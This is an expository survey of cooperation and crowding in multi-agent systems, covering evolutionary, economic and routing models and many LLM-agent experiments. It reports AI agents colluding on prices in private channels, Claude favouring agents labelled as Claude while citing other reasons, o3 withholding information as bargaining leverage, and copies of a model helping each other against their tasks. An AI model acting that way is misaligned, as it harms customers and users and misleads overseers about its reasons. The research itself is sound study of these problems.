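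Neither altruism nor parochialism can spread on its own. A tolerant altruist contributes to the public good but never fights, so free riders in the same group have more offspring. A parochial individual who isn't altruistic gives up peaceful exchange and doesn't fight. People with both traits do worst of all within their group, but war drives selection between groups, because a group with many such people is more likely to take over its neighbours' land.

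Choi and Bowles simulated 20 groups with 26 members in each generation, and a quarter of each generation moved to another group. According to their *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, every individual starts out tolerant and not altruistic. Over very long periods, the population usually had either many tolerant non-altruists and few wars, or a majority of parochial altruists. It occasionally switched abruptly between the two.

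Even when parochial altruists dominated, fighting was not constant, because groups with similar numbers of fighters seldom went to war. About 3.6% of the population died in war each generation, less than a third of the estimate for early human societies that Choi and Bowles use for comparison.

Some archaeologists think that estimate is far too high. In *The Prehistory of Warfare* (2013), Jonathan Haas and Matthew Piscitelli argued that skeletons more than about 10,000 years old show very few signs of war, and that researchers have wrongly assumed the distant past was as violent as recent societies. In *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands* (2013), Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined 148 killings in 21 mobile forager societies. More than half had a single killer, and most arose from accidents, personal quarrels and other causes that had little to do with war.

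The skeletal evidence is inconclusive, because few skeletons survive from that period and many fatal wounds leave no mark on bone. The model could also still hold if the estimate of deaths were much too high, since it requires less than a third of that number. But if war was almost absent until people settled in one place, it cannot have driven the evolution of altruism in the way Choi and Bowles describe.

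The model's assumptions also give reason for doubt. It leaves out people who are peaceful towards neighbours but fight when attacked, although such people could help a group survive without giving up peaceful exchange. Choi and Bowles also keep each group's size fixed unless it conquers territory, so altruism can't spread through cooperative groups growing faster. They did this to make conditions hard for altruism and isolate the effect of war, but their result that altruism fails without hostility therefore holds only under those conditions.

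Models also differ on the effect of group size. In Choi and Bowles's simulations, larger groups had fewer parochial altruists and fewer deaths in war, which fits the rule that large groups differ less from one another. In *War and the evolution of belligerence and bravery* (2008), however, Laurent Lehmann and Marcus Feldman found that selection for belligerence and bravery could be substantial even in large groups, if the victors gained mates and territory.

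### Sellers that keep prices high

A group can impose costs on outsiders without hostility towards them. Suppose four shops buy a product for 10 a unit, and 100 customers will pay up to 14 for it but always choose the cheapest shop. If all four charge 14, they split the customers evenly and earn 100 each. A shop that drops its price to 13.99 attracts every customer and earns 399. If the shops keep undercutting one another, which economists call Bertrand competition, the price falls to about 10 and the profits disappear.

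The shops face a social dilemma in which cooperating means keeping the price at 14. If they fail to cooperate, the customers save 400 in total. In this example, the shops' gain from cooperating equals the customers' loss. In a real market, a high price also makes some customers go without the product, so customers lose more than sellers gain.

Suppose the shops use grim trigger, so that one price cut ends the high price for good. If w is again the weight on the next round, a shop earns at least as much by keeping the price up as by cutting it once if

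w ≥ 1 − 1/n

where n is the number of shops. The minimum is 0.67 for three shops and 0.88 for eight, and it approaches 1 as more shops join. In the public goods game, the corresponding minimum never exceeds 1/r. Extra sellers should therefore make high prices harder to sustain, which is good for customers. Experiments with people agree. In *Two are few and four are many* (2004), Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler found that pairs of sellers sometimes colluded without talking, but groups of four or more did not. Their sellers chose quantities rather than prices.

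AI agents can collude in larger groups, at least when they can communicate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a Bertrand game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price of 10 and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One agent argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

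The agents also matched each other's prices to the penny when they could communicate only through a public board of listings. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but it is weaker evidence of collusion than an agreed minimum price. Sellers competing fiercely would also end up with identical prices, close to 10, and Anthropic doesn't state how high the matched prices were. Anthropic also doesn't compare three sellers with eight, so we can't tell from the experiment whether having more sellers made collusion harder.

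Anthropic suggests that agents collude easily when they tend to act alike. The same tendency led its agents to overload a shared task queue in another experiment. Sellers that act alike may settle on the same high price without much negotiation. But a real market would probably contain agents from several companies, with different instructions, and these might agree less easily.

Older and much simpler programs had already learned to keep prices up without talking. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues studied programs that learned by trial and error. On a profit scale where 0% is full competition and 100% is perfect collusion, two sellers reached about 85%, three reached 64% and four reached 56%. Adding sellers therefore weakened the collusion, as the theory predicts, but did not end it. When the researchers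 forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually raised their prices again. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, whereas Anthropic's agents reached an agreement in three.

Field evidence also suggests that pricing software can reduce competition. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations, inferring from the pattern of price changes which ones used the software. Stations that appeared to have adopted it raised their margins, but only if they had competitors nearby. Where two stations competed, margins rose only when both had adopted it. This is what one would expect if the programs had learned not to undercut each other.

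### Models that favour their own family

Agents may also favour some agents over others without any agreement. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested how five AI models treat other models. "Welfare regard" means considering how one's actions might benefit or harm others for their own sake. The researchers could observe only behaviour that looked like welfare regard, such as comforting another agent, giving it resources or protecting it during an experiment.

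Across seven settings, Claude Opus 4.8 behaved this way 38% of the time, compared with 27% to 32% for the other models. Claude did so 48% of the time when the other agent was also a Claude model, and 36% when the other agent came from another company. Gemini 3.1 Pro also favoured models from its own family, while Grok 4.3 treated other copies of Grok worse than it treated other models.

The other agent's label affected Claude's cooperation more than the model behind it. In one setting, another agent wanted resources that Claude could use for its own task. Claude gave up the resources 51% of the time when the other agent was GPT-5.5 labelled as Claude Opus 4.8, but only 15% of the time when it was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5. When the researchers varied the model and the label independently, only the label had a statistically significant effect.

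Claude seldom gave the label as its reason. It said that sharing was the most efficient choice in 76% of the sessions where it shared with an agent labelled as Claude. When it refused an agent with another label, it said in 87% of sessions that it was focusing on its own task. Claude rated Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as about equally capable, so a difference in expected ability does not explain the favouritism. A model might have better grounds to trust another that reasons as it does, but that would justify favouring agents that actually run on the same model, whatever their label.

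This could harm people as well as agents. Cassel and colleagues give the example of a lender whose AI agent offers less credit to customers represented by a GPT agent than to those represented by Claude. The harm would also depend on how common the biased family is. Suppose Claude agents help each other 48% of the time and help other agents 36% of the time, while non-Claude agents help everyone 36% of the time. If Claude agents make up 10% of the population, they receive help about 1 percentage point more often than others do. If they make up 80%, the gap is almost 10 points.

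Claude's bias was close to zero in two of the seven settings, and in a third it did not reappear when the researchers repeated the test. Instructions could also matter more than family. In a setting where agents shared capacity for testing software, Claude almost always gave some up when its instructions made it responsible for dividing capacity among all the agents, but almost never when they made it responsible only for its own service. Each test involved one agent's treatment of one other, so we cannot tell from the study whether favouritism would grow or fade in a large group.

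In a 2026 security incident that Cassel and colleagues discuss, hundreds of copies of an OpenAI model helped each other even when this hindered their own tasks. Group size alone therefore does not necessarily lead copies to free ride.

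## When each agent pursues only its own objective

Selfish agents can benefit a whole population, as players of the public goods game do when r is greater than n. In most of the games so far, however, self-interest makes the total outcome worse. The price of anarchy measures how much worse, by dividing the total cost when each agent minimises its own cost by the lowest possible total cost. A value of 1 means that self-interest does not increase the total cost.

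### Pigou's two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou gave the classic example in 1920. Drivers can choose between two roads from one town to another. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it, so it takes half an hour if half of them do and an hour if all of them do. Since the narrow road never takes longer than the wide one, self-interested drivers all end up on it, and everyone's trip takes an hour.

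If half the drivers took the wide road, they would still travel for an hour, but the other half would need only 30 minutes. The average would be 0.75 hours, and no other split does better. The price of anarchy is therefore 1/0.75, or 4/3.

The loss arises because drivers consider their own travel time but not the delay they cause others. Suppose one of 1,000 drivers on the narrow road moves to the wide road. That driver gains nothing, but the other 999 save 3.6 seconds each, almost an hour in total. A toll equal in value to the delay each driver causes would correct this. At the best split, the toll would be worth half an hour of a driver's time, making the two roads equally attractive. Counting both time and money, every driver would then be as badly off as before unless the city returned the toll money to them.

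More drivers don't necessarily make the loss worse. In the table, the roads stay the same and each driver on the narrow road adds a thousandth of an hour to everyone's trip there.

| Drivers | Average hours, self-interested | Average hours, best split | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.875 | 1.14 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.975 | 1.03 |

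With 500 drivers, the selfish choice is also the best one. Beyond 1,000, extra drivers take the wide road, where they slow nobody down. In the public goods game with r = 2, by contrast, the best total is twice the selfish total in any group of more than two players.

### Why a new road can slow everyone down

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess found that adding a road can make every trip longer. Suppose there are two routes, each with a wide stretch that always takes one hour and a narrow stretch that takes x hours when a fraction x of all drivers use it. Half the drivers take each route, so every trip takes 1.5 hours. Then a very short link opens that lets drivers use both narrow stretches and skip the wide ones. The first driver to try it takes only an hour, but once everyone uses it, each narrow stretch takes an hour and the trip takes 2 hours. A driver who goes back to an old route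 saves no time, because the wide stretch takes as long as the crowded narrow stretch it replaces.

The price of anarchy is again 4/3. In *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* (2002), Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that it can't be higher in any road network where delays increase linearly with traffic and each driver is a tiny part of that traffic. This limit doesn't depend on the number of drivers.

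The 4/3 bound follows from a short argument. Let C be the total travel time when drivers are selfish and C* the lowest possible total. If every road's delay were fixed at its selfish level, no driver could save time by changing route, so even the best plan would take at least C in total. C* can be lower only because the best plan makes some roads less crowded. Suppose a road's delay is ax + b when x drivers use it, and it carries f drivers when everyone is selfish and g under the best plan. Fixing the delay overstates the best plan's total time on that road by g × a(f − g). This is at most af²/4, which is at most a quarter of f(af + b), the total time selfish drivers spend there. Adding up all the roads, C is at most C* + C/4, so C is at most 4/3 of C*.

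The damage can be much greater when congestion sets in suddenly. If Pigou's narrow road takes x¹⁰ hours, it is fast until it's nearly full. Selfish drivers still travel for an hour, but the best split sends about 79% of them down the narrow road and cuts the average to 17 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 3.5. The damage can also be greater when there are only a few drivers. George Christodoulou and Elias Koutsoupias showed in *The Price of Anarchy of Finite Congestion Games* (2005) that with straight-line delays, the ratio can reach 2.5 if each driver makes up a noticeable share of the traffic.

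### Climbing a hill together

Selfish drivers who change roads one at a time eventually stop switching. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley described the general reason in *Potential Games* (1996). In a potential game, a single function of everybody's actions, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes action. Every selfish improvement therefore raises the potential. If the numbers of players and actions are finite, the potential can't keep rising forever, so the players must reach a point where nobody can gain by changing action alone. That point is a Nash equilibrium.

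In a potential game, whenever one player changes their action to get a higher payoff, a shared function called the potential also rises, but the group's total payoff can fall. The public goods game is an example. With a multiplier of r = 2 and 64 players, each extra contributor lowers the potential by 0.97 but raises the total payoff by 1. Players who keep improving their own payoffs therefore stop contributing one by one, until the total is as low as possible.

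On Pigou's roads, where drivers minimise travel time, the potential is what the total travel time would be if drivers joined the narrow road one by one and each was slowed only by those already there. Their combined time on that road would then be x²/2, half the true figure of x². Selfish drivers end up minimising x²/2 + 1 − x, which is lowest when x is 1, whereas the true average time, x² + 1 − x, is lowest when x is 1/2.

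Giving every player the group's total as their payoff makes that total the potential, but players can still get stuck at a local maximum below the highest total. In the collective-risk game with 64 players and a threshold of 32, the total is 64 if nobody contributes. Each of the first 31 contributions lowers the total by 1, leaving it at 33, and the thirty-second raises it to 160. If nobody is contributing and players change their choices one at a time, even players who want only the highest total will stay at 64. Wanting the best for everyone removes the temptation to free ride, but each player still needs a reason to expect others to contribute too.

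### Rewarding agents for the total

Designers who train several agents can choose what each one learns to pursue. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and repeats those that earned a high reward. If the reward is the agent's own payoff in the r = 2 game, contributing changes that reward by 2/n − 1, so agents learn to keep their units. If every agent instead receives the group's total payoff, called a team reward, contributing raises the reward by 1 at any group size.

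Each agent raises the team reward by choosing the right action, but the reward also varies with what the other agents do. Suppose all the others are still learning and contribute at random half the time. The table shows the standard deviation their choices add to the total, and how many rounds an agent needs with each action to detect the difference of 1, counted as detected when it is twice its standard error.

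| Agents | Effect of contributing on own payoff | Effect on the total | Variation caused by the others | Rounds needed with each action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.5 | +1 | 0.9 | 6 |
| 64 | −0.97 | +1 | 4.0 | 126 |
| 1,000 | −0.998 | +1 | 15.8 | about 2,000 |

The number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of agents. Using the group's average instead of its total doesn't help, because averaging shrinks each agent's effect and the noise equally.

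David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed a solution in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001). Their reward is the difference that an agent's action makes:

D = G − G₋ᵢ

Agent i's reward is D = G − G₋ᵢ, where G is the group's total and G₋ᵢ is what the total would have been if agent i had taken some fixed default action and everyone else had acted the same. Agent i cannot affect G₋ᵢ, so any action that raises D raises G by the same amount. The subtraction also removes whatever would have happened anyway. In the public goods game, with "keep" as the default, D is 1 for an agent that contributes and 0 for one that doesn't, whatever the others do. An agent therefore needs to try each action only once to learn which is better, even in a group of 1,000. Wolpert and Tumer called one version the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what his town would have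 been like without him.

On Pigou's roads, with "stay at home" as the default action, a driver's difference reward subtracts both the driver's own travel time and the delay the driver causes others. This reward affects a learning agent the same way a toll affects a selfish driver.

To calculate D, the designer has to know what the total would have been under the default action. This is easy with a formula for the total. Without one, the designer may have to rerun a simulation for each agent, which means 64 extra runs per round with 64 agents. The calculation also holds the other agents' actions fixed, although they might have responded to the change. The difference reward doesn't solve the threshold problem either, since a lone contributor in the collective-risk game gets a difference reward of −1.

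A related difficulty is that some rewards appear only when several agents act together. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this by assigning credit to sets of agents as well as to individuals.

Teams of language models also need this kind of credit. Some now take up to 1,500 coordinated steps on a task, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), and a single reward at the end gives each decision a weak and noisy signal. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) gives each agent a reward for its own contribution in addition to the shared reward. It measures contributions with Shapley values, which average what an agent adds to the team over every order in which the agents could join.

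Neither team rewards nor difference rewards account for anything the designer leaves out of the total. If a designer rewarded four shops for their joint profit, they would learn to keep the price at 14, at their customers' expense. Both methods also require someone who can set every agent's reward. A company can do that for its own agents but not for assistants that belong to different users. A city, however, can charge a toll to drivers it doesn't otherwise control.

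### Two hundred agents and a lake

*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) compared several kinds of learning agent in a fishing game with 5 to 200 agents. The game comes from GovSim, a simulation that *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced to test LLM agents. The lake holds up to 20 tons of fish per agent. Each month the agents choose their catches, and then the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity. If every agent takes 10 tons a month, the fish last the full 12 months and each agent catches 120 tons.

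While the lake is below capacity, each ton of fish left in it becomes two tons, which all n agents can fish. If they share it equally, each gets 2/n of a ton, the same return as in the public goods game with r = 2.

The table shows the average catch per agent after a million training steps. The percentages show how often agents tried a random catch while learning.

| Agents | Own catch as reward | Team reward, 10% random | Team reward, 30% random | Team reward, 50% random | "What if we all did this?" |
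|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 113 | 62 | 2 | 120 |
| 10 | 20 | 107 | 30 | 0 | 120 |
| 100 | 20 | 32 | 40 | 12 | 120 |
| 200 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 48 | 120 |

Agents that learned from their own catch emptied the lake in the first month at every group size. The team reward worked well in small groups if agents rarely experimented, but it failed with 200 agents. This failure fits the idea that noise hides each agent's effect, since one agent that takes 10 more tons changes the average catch by only 0.05 tons. Even in the small groups where the team reward worked, some agents caught much more than others, because the reward depended only on the average.

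Groups of 5 also did badly under the team reward when agents experimented half the time, so noise can't explain all of that reward's problems. A random catch averages 21 tons, so an agent that fishes at random half the time averages 10.5 tons even if it otherwise takes nothing, which is more than the sustainable 10 tons. Each agent probably learned to fish less to make up for the others' experiments. When the experiments stopped, hardly any agents fished.

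The last column shows Kant-Q, the method Bharadwaj and colleagues propose, in which each agent learns which catch would be best if all agents took the same amount. It is called Kant-Q because the economist John Roemer named this way of choosing after the philosopher Immanuel Kant. The agents agree in advance on a shared sequence of random numbers, so they all try the same catch at the same time. Each agent then learns as if it had a private lake of 20 tons, however many other agents there are.

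The shared sequence is essential because agents that experiment separately update their estimates only in the rare months when they all happen to choose the same catch. Five agents that each experiment half the time and choose among eight catches would all try a given catch that none of them favours about once in a million attempts. Groups of 5 that learned this way caught 50 tons each, and groups of 200 caught 20.

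Kant-Q also requires every agent to be in the same position and use the same method. Its agents don't detect or punish an agent that always takes as much as it can. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test difference rewards, so their results don't show whether such rewards would have saved the lake with 200 agents.

### What happens if everyone does the same?

Piatti and colleagues had asked language models the same "what if everybody does that?" question two years earlier. Five copies of one model shared a lake, a pasture or a river, with instructions meant to encourage neither greed nor cooperation. Each month the agents privately chose how much to take, saw what everyone had taken and then talked.

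Most models of the time ruined the resource almost at once. The best, GPT-4o, kept it going for all 12 months in 53% of runs. When the researchers let four GPT-4o agents run for three months and then added a newcomer that pursued only its own profit, the share of runs that lasted all 12 months fell to 33%, and the average catch fell by almost half. Discussion helped the agents limit overuse, which rose by 22% when the researchers ran the four most successful models without it.

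Piatti and colleagues then added a sentence to each agent's memory, stating that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount and giving the exact figure for that month. Groups lasted 4 months longer on average.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, found much the same in the fishing game, with three runs per model. With the sentence added, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini lasted 12 months instead of 1, and Llama-3-70B lasted 12 instead of 2, but Llama-2 still emptied the lake in the first month. GPT-4o lasted 12 months either way, but the sentence raised its catch from 71 tons per agent to 116, because without it the model had fished less than the lake could sustain.

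Silverio and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Reproducibility Study* that most of this large improvement came from the agents knowing the right number, rather than from thinking about everyone and becoming more considerate. Across a wider range of prompts, those with explicit figures consistently did better than abstract ethical ones. GPT-4o's larger catch also fits this explanation, since an agent that had only become more considerate would have no reason to fish more.

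Newer models depend less on the hint. In tests by Curvo and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-turbo both sustained the lake for 12 months without it. In *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to reason did better than general models of similar size, and that explicit limits mattered most for older models. Silverio and colleagues found that even a fairly small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, could sustain the resource.

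This success does not show that the models put the group first, because an agent that cares only about its own catch over a year also benefits if the fish last. In GovSim, the other agents can also see and discuss how much it takes. Tewolde and colleagues removed both the long-term benefit and the scrutiny when they told newer models to maximise their own points in games played once, and those models defected almost every time.

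Models can also behave differently when the same problem is described in another way. Curvo and colleagues rewrote the fishing game as a shared house where rubbish piles up and agents spend effort to remove it. The mathematics stayed the same, but GPT-4o-mini, which had emptied the lake in a month, kept the house liveable for all 12 months. Some groups discussed taking turns, which they had never done when fishing. The researchers suggest that the models had learned the custom of sharing household chores from their training data.

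When different models share a lake, the outcome can depend heavily on the first move. Four copies of DeepSeek-V3 and one of GPT-4o-mini kept the lake from collapsing for 12 months, partly because DeepSeek-V3 persuaded GPT-4o-mini to take less. With two copies of DeepSeek-V3 and three of GPT-4o-mini, the lake collapsed in the first month, before the agents could talk.

Agents can do better even without discussion if they work out who should do what. In *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), agents in GovSim derived a division of labour from their public roles and current situation. They caught a total of 400, compared with 207 for agents that tried to predict each other's choices.

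### Told to help, at no cost to themselves

GovSim's agents had to work out for themselves that restraint would benefit them. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed that difficulty by telling ten copies of a model to maximise the system's overall revenue and to cooperate with each other. Each agent had two tasks at a time, and each task needed four pieces of information, many of which other agents held. A public directory listed who had what. Agents could request and send any piece, without limit and at no cost, and a sender kept its own copy. Only the agent that submitted a task earned money for it, so withholding information gained the holder nothing directly.

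A simple program completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds by requesting every missing piece, answering every request and submitting every finished task. The second column of the table shows the share of this total that eight models from 2025 completed. The other columns show results when the researchers automated one side of the exchange, spelled out the program's three steps in the instructions, or gave a bonus for each piece shared.

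| Model | Group objective only | Requests automated | Replies automated | Steps spelled out | Bonus for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 81% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 69% | 62% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 63% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% | 82% | 67% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 77% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% | 37% | 33% |
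| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 31% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 10% | 7% |

o3 could plainly do the work, because it reached 95% when the system answered its requests automatically. Its written thoughts suggest why it did so badly otherwise. About 39% of them mentioned withholding information, gaining leverage or putting its own tasks first, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had no such thoughts. One read, "Q50 (value 100) will be a great bargaining chip." No rule of the game called for bargaining, and agents that bargained only delayed each other.

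Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini did badly mainly because they failed to cooperate, since they still did badly when the system made their requests for them. The evidence for o3-mini is weak. Only 0.1% of its thoughts mentioned withholding, and it did far better when it made its own requests. With requests automated, it still answered 77% of them but submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had all the information. o3 submitted only 43%. Not submitting finished work isn't a form of withholding, so the many automatic requests may have distracted these models.

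The instruction to maximise total revenue did not tell agents how to do so. Spelling out three steps roughly doubled the output of GPT-5-mini and nearly doubled that of DeepSeek-R1. For o3, a private reward worked better than the steps, and a bonus of a tenth of a task's value for each piece shared almost tripled its output. An agent whose real objective was the group's revenue would not have needed the bonus, because sharing already served that objective. Telling a model what to maximise is therefore different from training it on a team reward, and neither guarantees that it will pursue the total.

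The researchers also doubled the number of agents to 20. The simple program's output doubled to 400 tasks, but most of the models produced a smaller share of the possible output than they had with ten agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 79% to 73%, Claude Sonnet 4 from 65% to 51% and DeepSeek-R1 from more than 40% to 20%, though DeepSeek-R1's results varied widely between runs. Only o3 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had done worst with ten agents, improved slightly. Yadav and colleagues report much steeper falls in the share of ready tasks that agents submitted, but their figures for 20 agents equal the number of completed tasks divided by 400, so they can't be compared with the figures for ten. The smaller falls in output still matter because these agents shared one objective and had nothing to gain by free riding. Each agent had more messages to read and more requests to answer, and completed fewer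 tasks on average.

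## Crowding when many agents reason alike

Agents that reason alike can crowd together even when each of them would do better by choosing differently. This differs from Pigou's two roads, where selfish drivers all end up on the narrow road but none of them could save time by leaving it.

### The El Farol bar

Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, gave the standard example, inspired by El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week, 100 people decide whether to go. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 come. They can't consult each other and know only how many people came in past weeks.

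When everyone acts on the same forecast of crowding, the forecast turns out wrong. Suppose 100 people each want to visit a place only if it won't be crowded. If 35 came last week and everyone expects 35 again, all 100 go. The next week they all expect 100 and stay home, and the week after that they expect nobody and all go again.

Arthur simulated 100 people who forecast attendance in different ways. Each had several rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and acted on whichever had been most accurate. Attendance never settled, but it averaged 60. If most people's rules had predicted a crowd for a while, few people would have come, and the rules that predicted low attendance would have gained followers. This correction works only if the rules make different predictions. Arthur pointed out that if every rule predicted fewer than 60, all 100 people would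 always turn up.

### Why independence matters more in a large population

People could also do well without forecasting. If each of the 100 flips a fair coin to decide whether to go, average attendance is 50, and 60 or more come in only about 3% of weeks.

This works because independent choices largely cancel out, and they do so better in larger populations. Suppose each of N agents uses a resource with probability p, and the correlation between any two agents' choices is ρ. The share of agents who use it then has a standard deviation of

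√(p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N)

The table shows this for p = 0.5, in percentage points.

| Agents | Independent choices | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 | 21.8 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 16.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 15.8 |

A slight tendency to choose alike hardly matters among 10 agents, but among 10,000 it makes demand about 30 times as variable as it would be if they chose independently. A system that copes with 10 similar agents may therefore need far more spare capacity per agent to serve 10,000 than planners would expect.

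Copies of one AI model are especially likely to make the same choices. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) explains that agents with the same policy and the same observations have the same probability of taking each action. If the policy is deterministic, they all act identically, so they cannot reach the best outcome in a game that requires them to act differently.

Language models vary their answers at random, but often too little. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues gave people and 16 models open-ended prompts, such as to name a city. When pairs were rewarded for giving different answers, two copies of the same model still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 4% for two people, even though the models often explained correctly that they should pick something obscure. When pairs were rewarded for matching, the copies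 agreed 72% of the time and people 31%. Similarity therefore helps agents settle on a convention but makes it harder for them to spread out. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports the same contrast.

Making the models' output more random reduced agreement in both tasks, and so did pairing different models. Neither change is an improvement for agents that sometimes need to match and sometimes need to differ.

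### Nine jobs and two servers

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) measured how much work crowding leaves unfinished. Sixteen agents each had one job to complete before a deadline. In each round, an agent could send its job to server A, send it to server B or wait. Server A was down at first, but once it recovered it could take six jobs a round. Server B could always take two. The status report was two rounds out of date, so it still listed A as unavailable after the recovery.

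In the main test, the researchers scripted the early rounds so that one agent had just succeeded at server A and nine jobs were left with one round to go. They told all nine remaining agents about this success. With Claude Haiku 5.5, every agent in all 24 groups chose A. In each group, A completed six jobs, server B received none, and three jobs missed the deadline. If seven agents had chosen A and two had chosen B, they would have completed eight jobs.

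The news was true, and it helped in this test, although crowding reduced the benefit. Without the news, only about a quarter of the Haiku agents tried A, and more jobs missed the deadline.

The waste came from the agents' uniform response, not from selfishness. An agent that joined eight others at A had a 6 in 9 chance of finishing its job, but it would have been certain to finish at B. If each agent had instead chosen A with probability 0.81, none could have gained by choosing differently, and the group would have completed 7.29 jobs on average. The best shared probability, 0.74, gives an average of 7.40. By the logic of the price of anarchy, self-interest reduces the group's output by only about 0.1 jobs here, whereas the uniform response reduced it by 1.4.

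The agents did not know that only nine of them were left, but when Ezaki and colleagues told them, the Haiku agents still all chose A. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 also sent nearly every request to A. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the opposite problem, sending about two thirds of its requests to the smaller server and completing only 4.9 jobs on average.

### Random numbers, rules and roles

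The researchers then added a number between 0 and 1 to each agent's prompt, without any instructions for using it. In some groups all nine agents had the same number, and in others each had a different one. The table shows the average number of jobs completed, out of a possible eight.

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
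| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The last two columns come from the same prompts, grouped differently. Sol sent 160 of its 216 requests to A when groupmates shared a number and 158 when they didn't, so its overall preference for A hardly changed. In another test, Sol never chose B when its number was below 0.7 and chose it two thirds of the time otherwise. When group members shared a number, they tended to fall on the same side of that cutoff.

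Haiku ignored the numbers until it had a rule telling it to choose B if the number was below 0.22 and A otherwise. Haiku and Sol both followed this rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. A partial rule told agents with low numbers to choose B and let the others choose freely. Under this rule, Luna's completions fell from 6.25 to 5.25 because more than half of the others also chose B.

When agents choose servers using random numbers, the number of agents at each server varies by chance. Assigning two particular agents to B and the rest to A would complete all eight jobs every time, but somebody has to make the assignment, and every agent has to know what its role requires. Giving agents named roles may not be enough. In a test where identical agents had to pick different targets, Yuan and colleagues gave each agent a public role, Leader or Follower. With the models' randomness turned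 off, the agents completed no episodes, with or without the roles.

Crowding also does no harm when there is enough room. When only six jobs were left, or when the agents had one more round, all the Haiku agents still chose A and finished every job that could have been finished.

### A warning that keeps drivers in the jam

Asking agents to think about each other doesn't necessarily spread them out. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini commute on two identical roads. A trip takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers on that road, so it takes 60 minutes if they split evenly and 100 if everyone takes the same road.

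Each day, a broadcast told the agents which road had been less crowded the day before. With this tip alone, trips averaged 64 minutes. When the researchers added a warning that many drivers were expected to see the tip and switch, about 96% of the agents used the same road, and trips averaged 95 minutes. The agents stayed away from the empty road because they expected everyone else to go there. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent that switched alone would have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26, but few tried it. None of the ten simulated populations escaped the jam in 100 rounds.

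Groups of 20 people who saw the same warning averaged 62 minutes, the same as if they had flipped coins. They didn't need to be clever to do this, because their habits differed. Some regularly took the recommended road and others regularly avoided it, and most kept their habits throughout the game, whereas almost all the agents avoided the recommended road.

How badly agents crowded depended on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes to trips with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before choosing, trips under the warning took 70 to 75 minutes. But GPT-6 Luna, which reasons by default, crowded onto one road even without the warning. Every agent was prompted to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged second-guessing.

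When 15 agents and 5 people shared the roads, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44, because most of the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. In a city where most commuters relied on the same assistant, those who ignored it might get to work faster.

Information about others' past choices can also cause crowding. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) varied how many of each other's past choices ten identical agents could see. Seeing more tended to lower the group's total payoff in an El Farol game, but not in games where agents succeed by making the same choice. The experiments used only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B.

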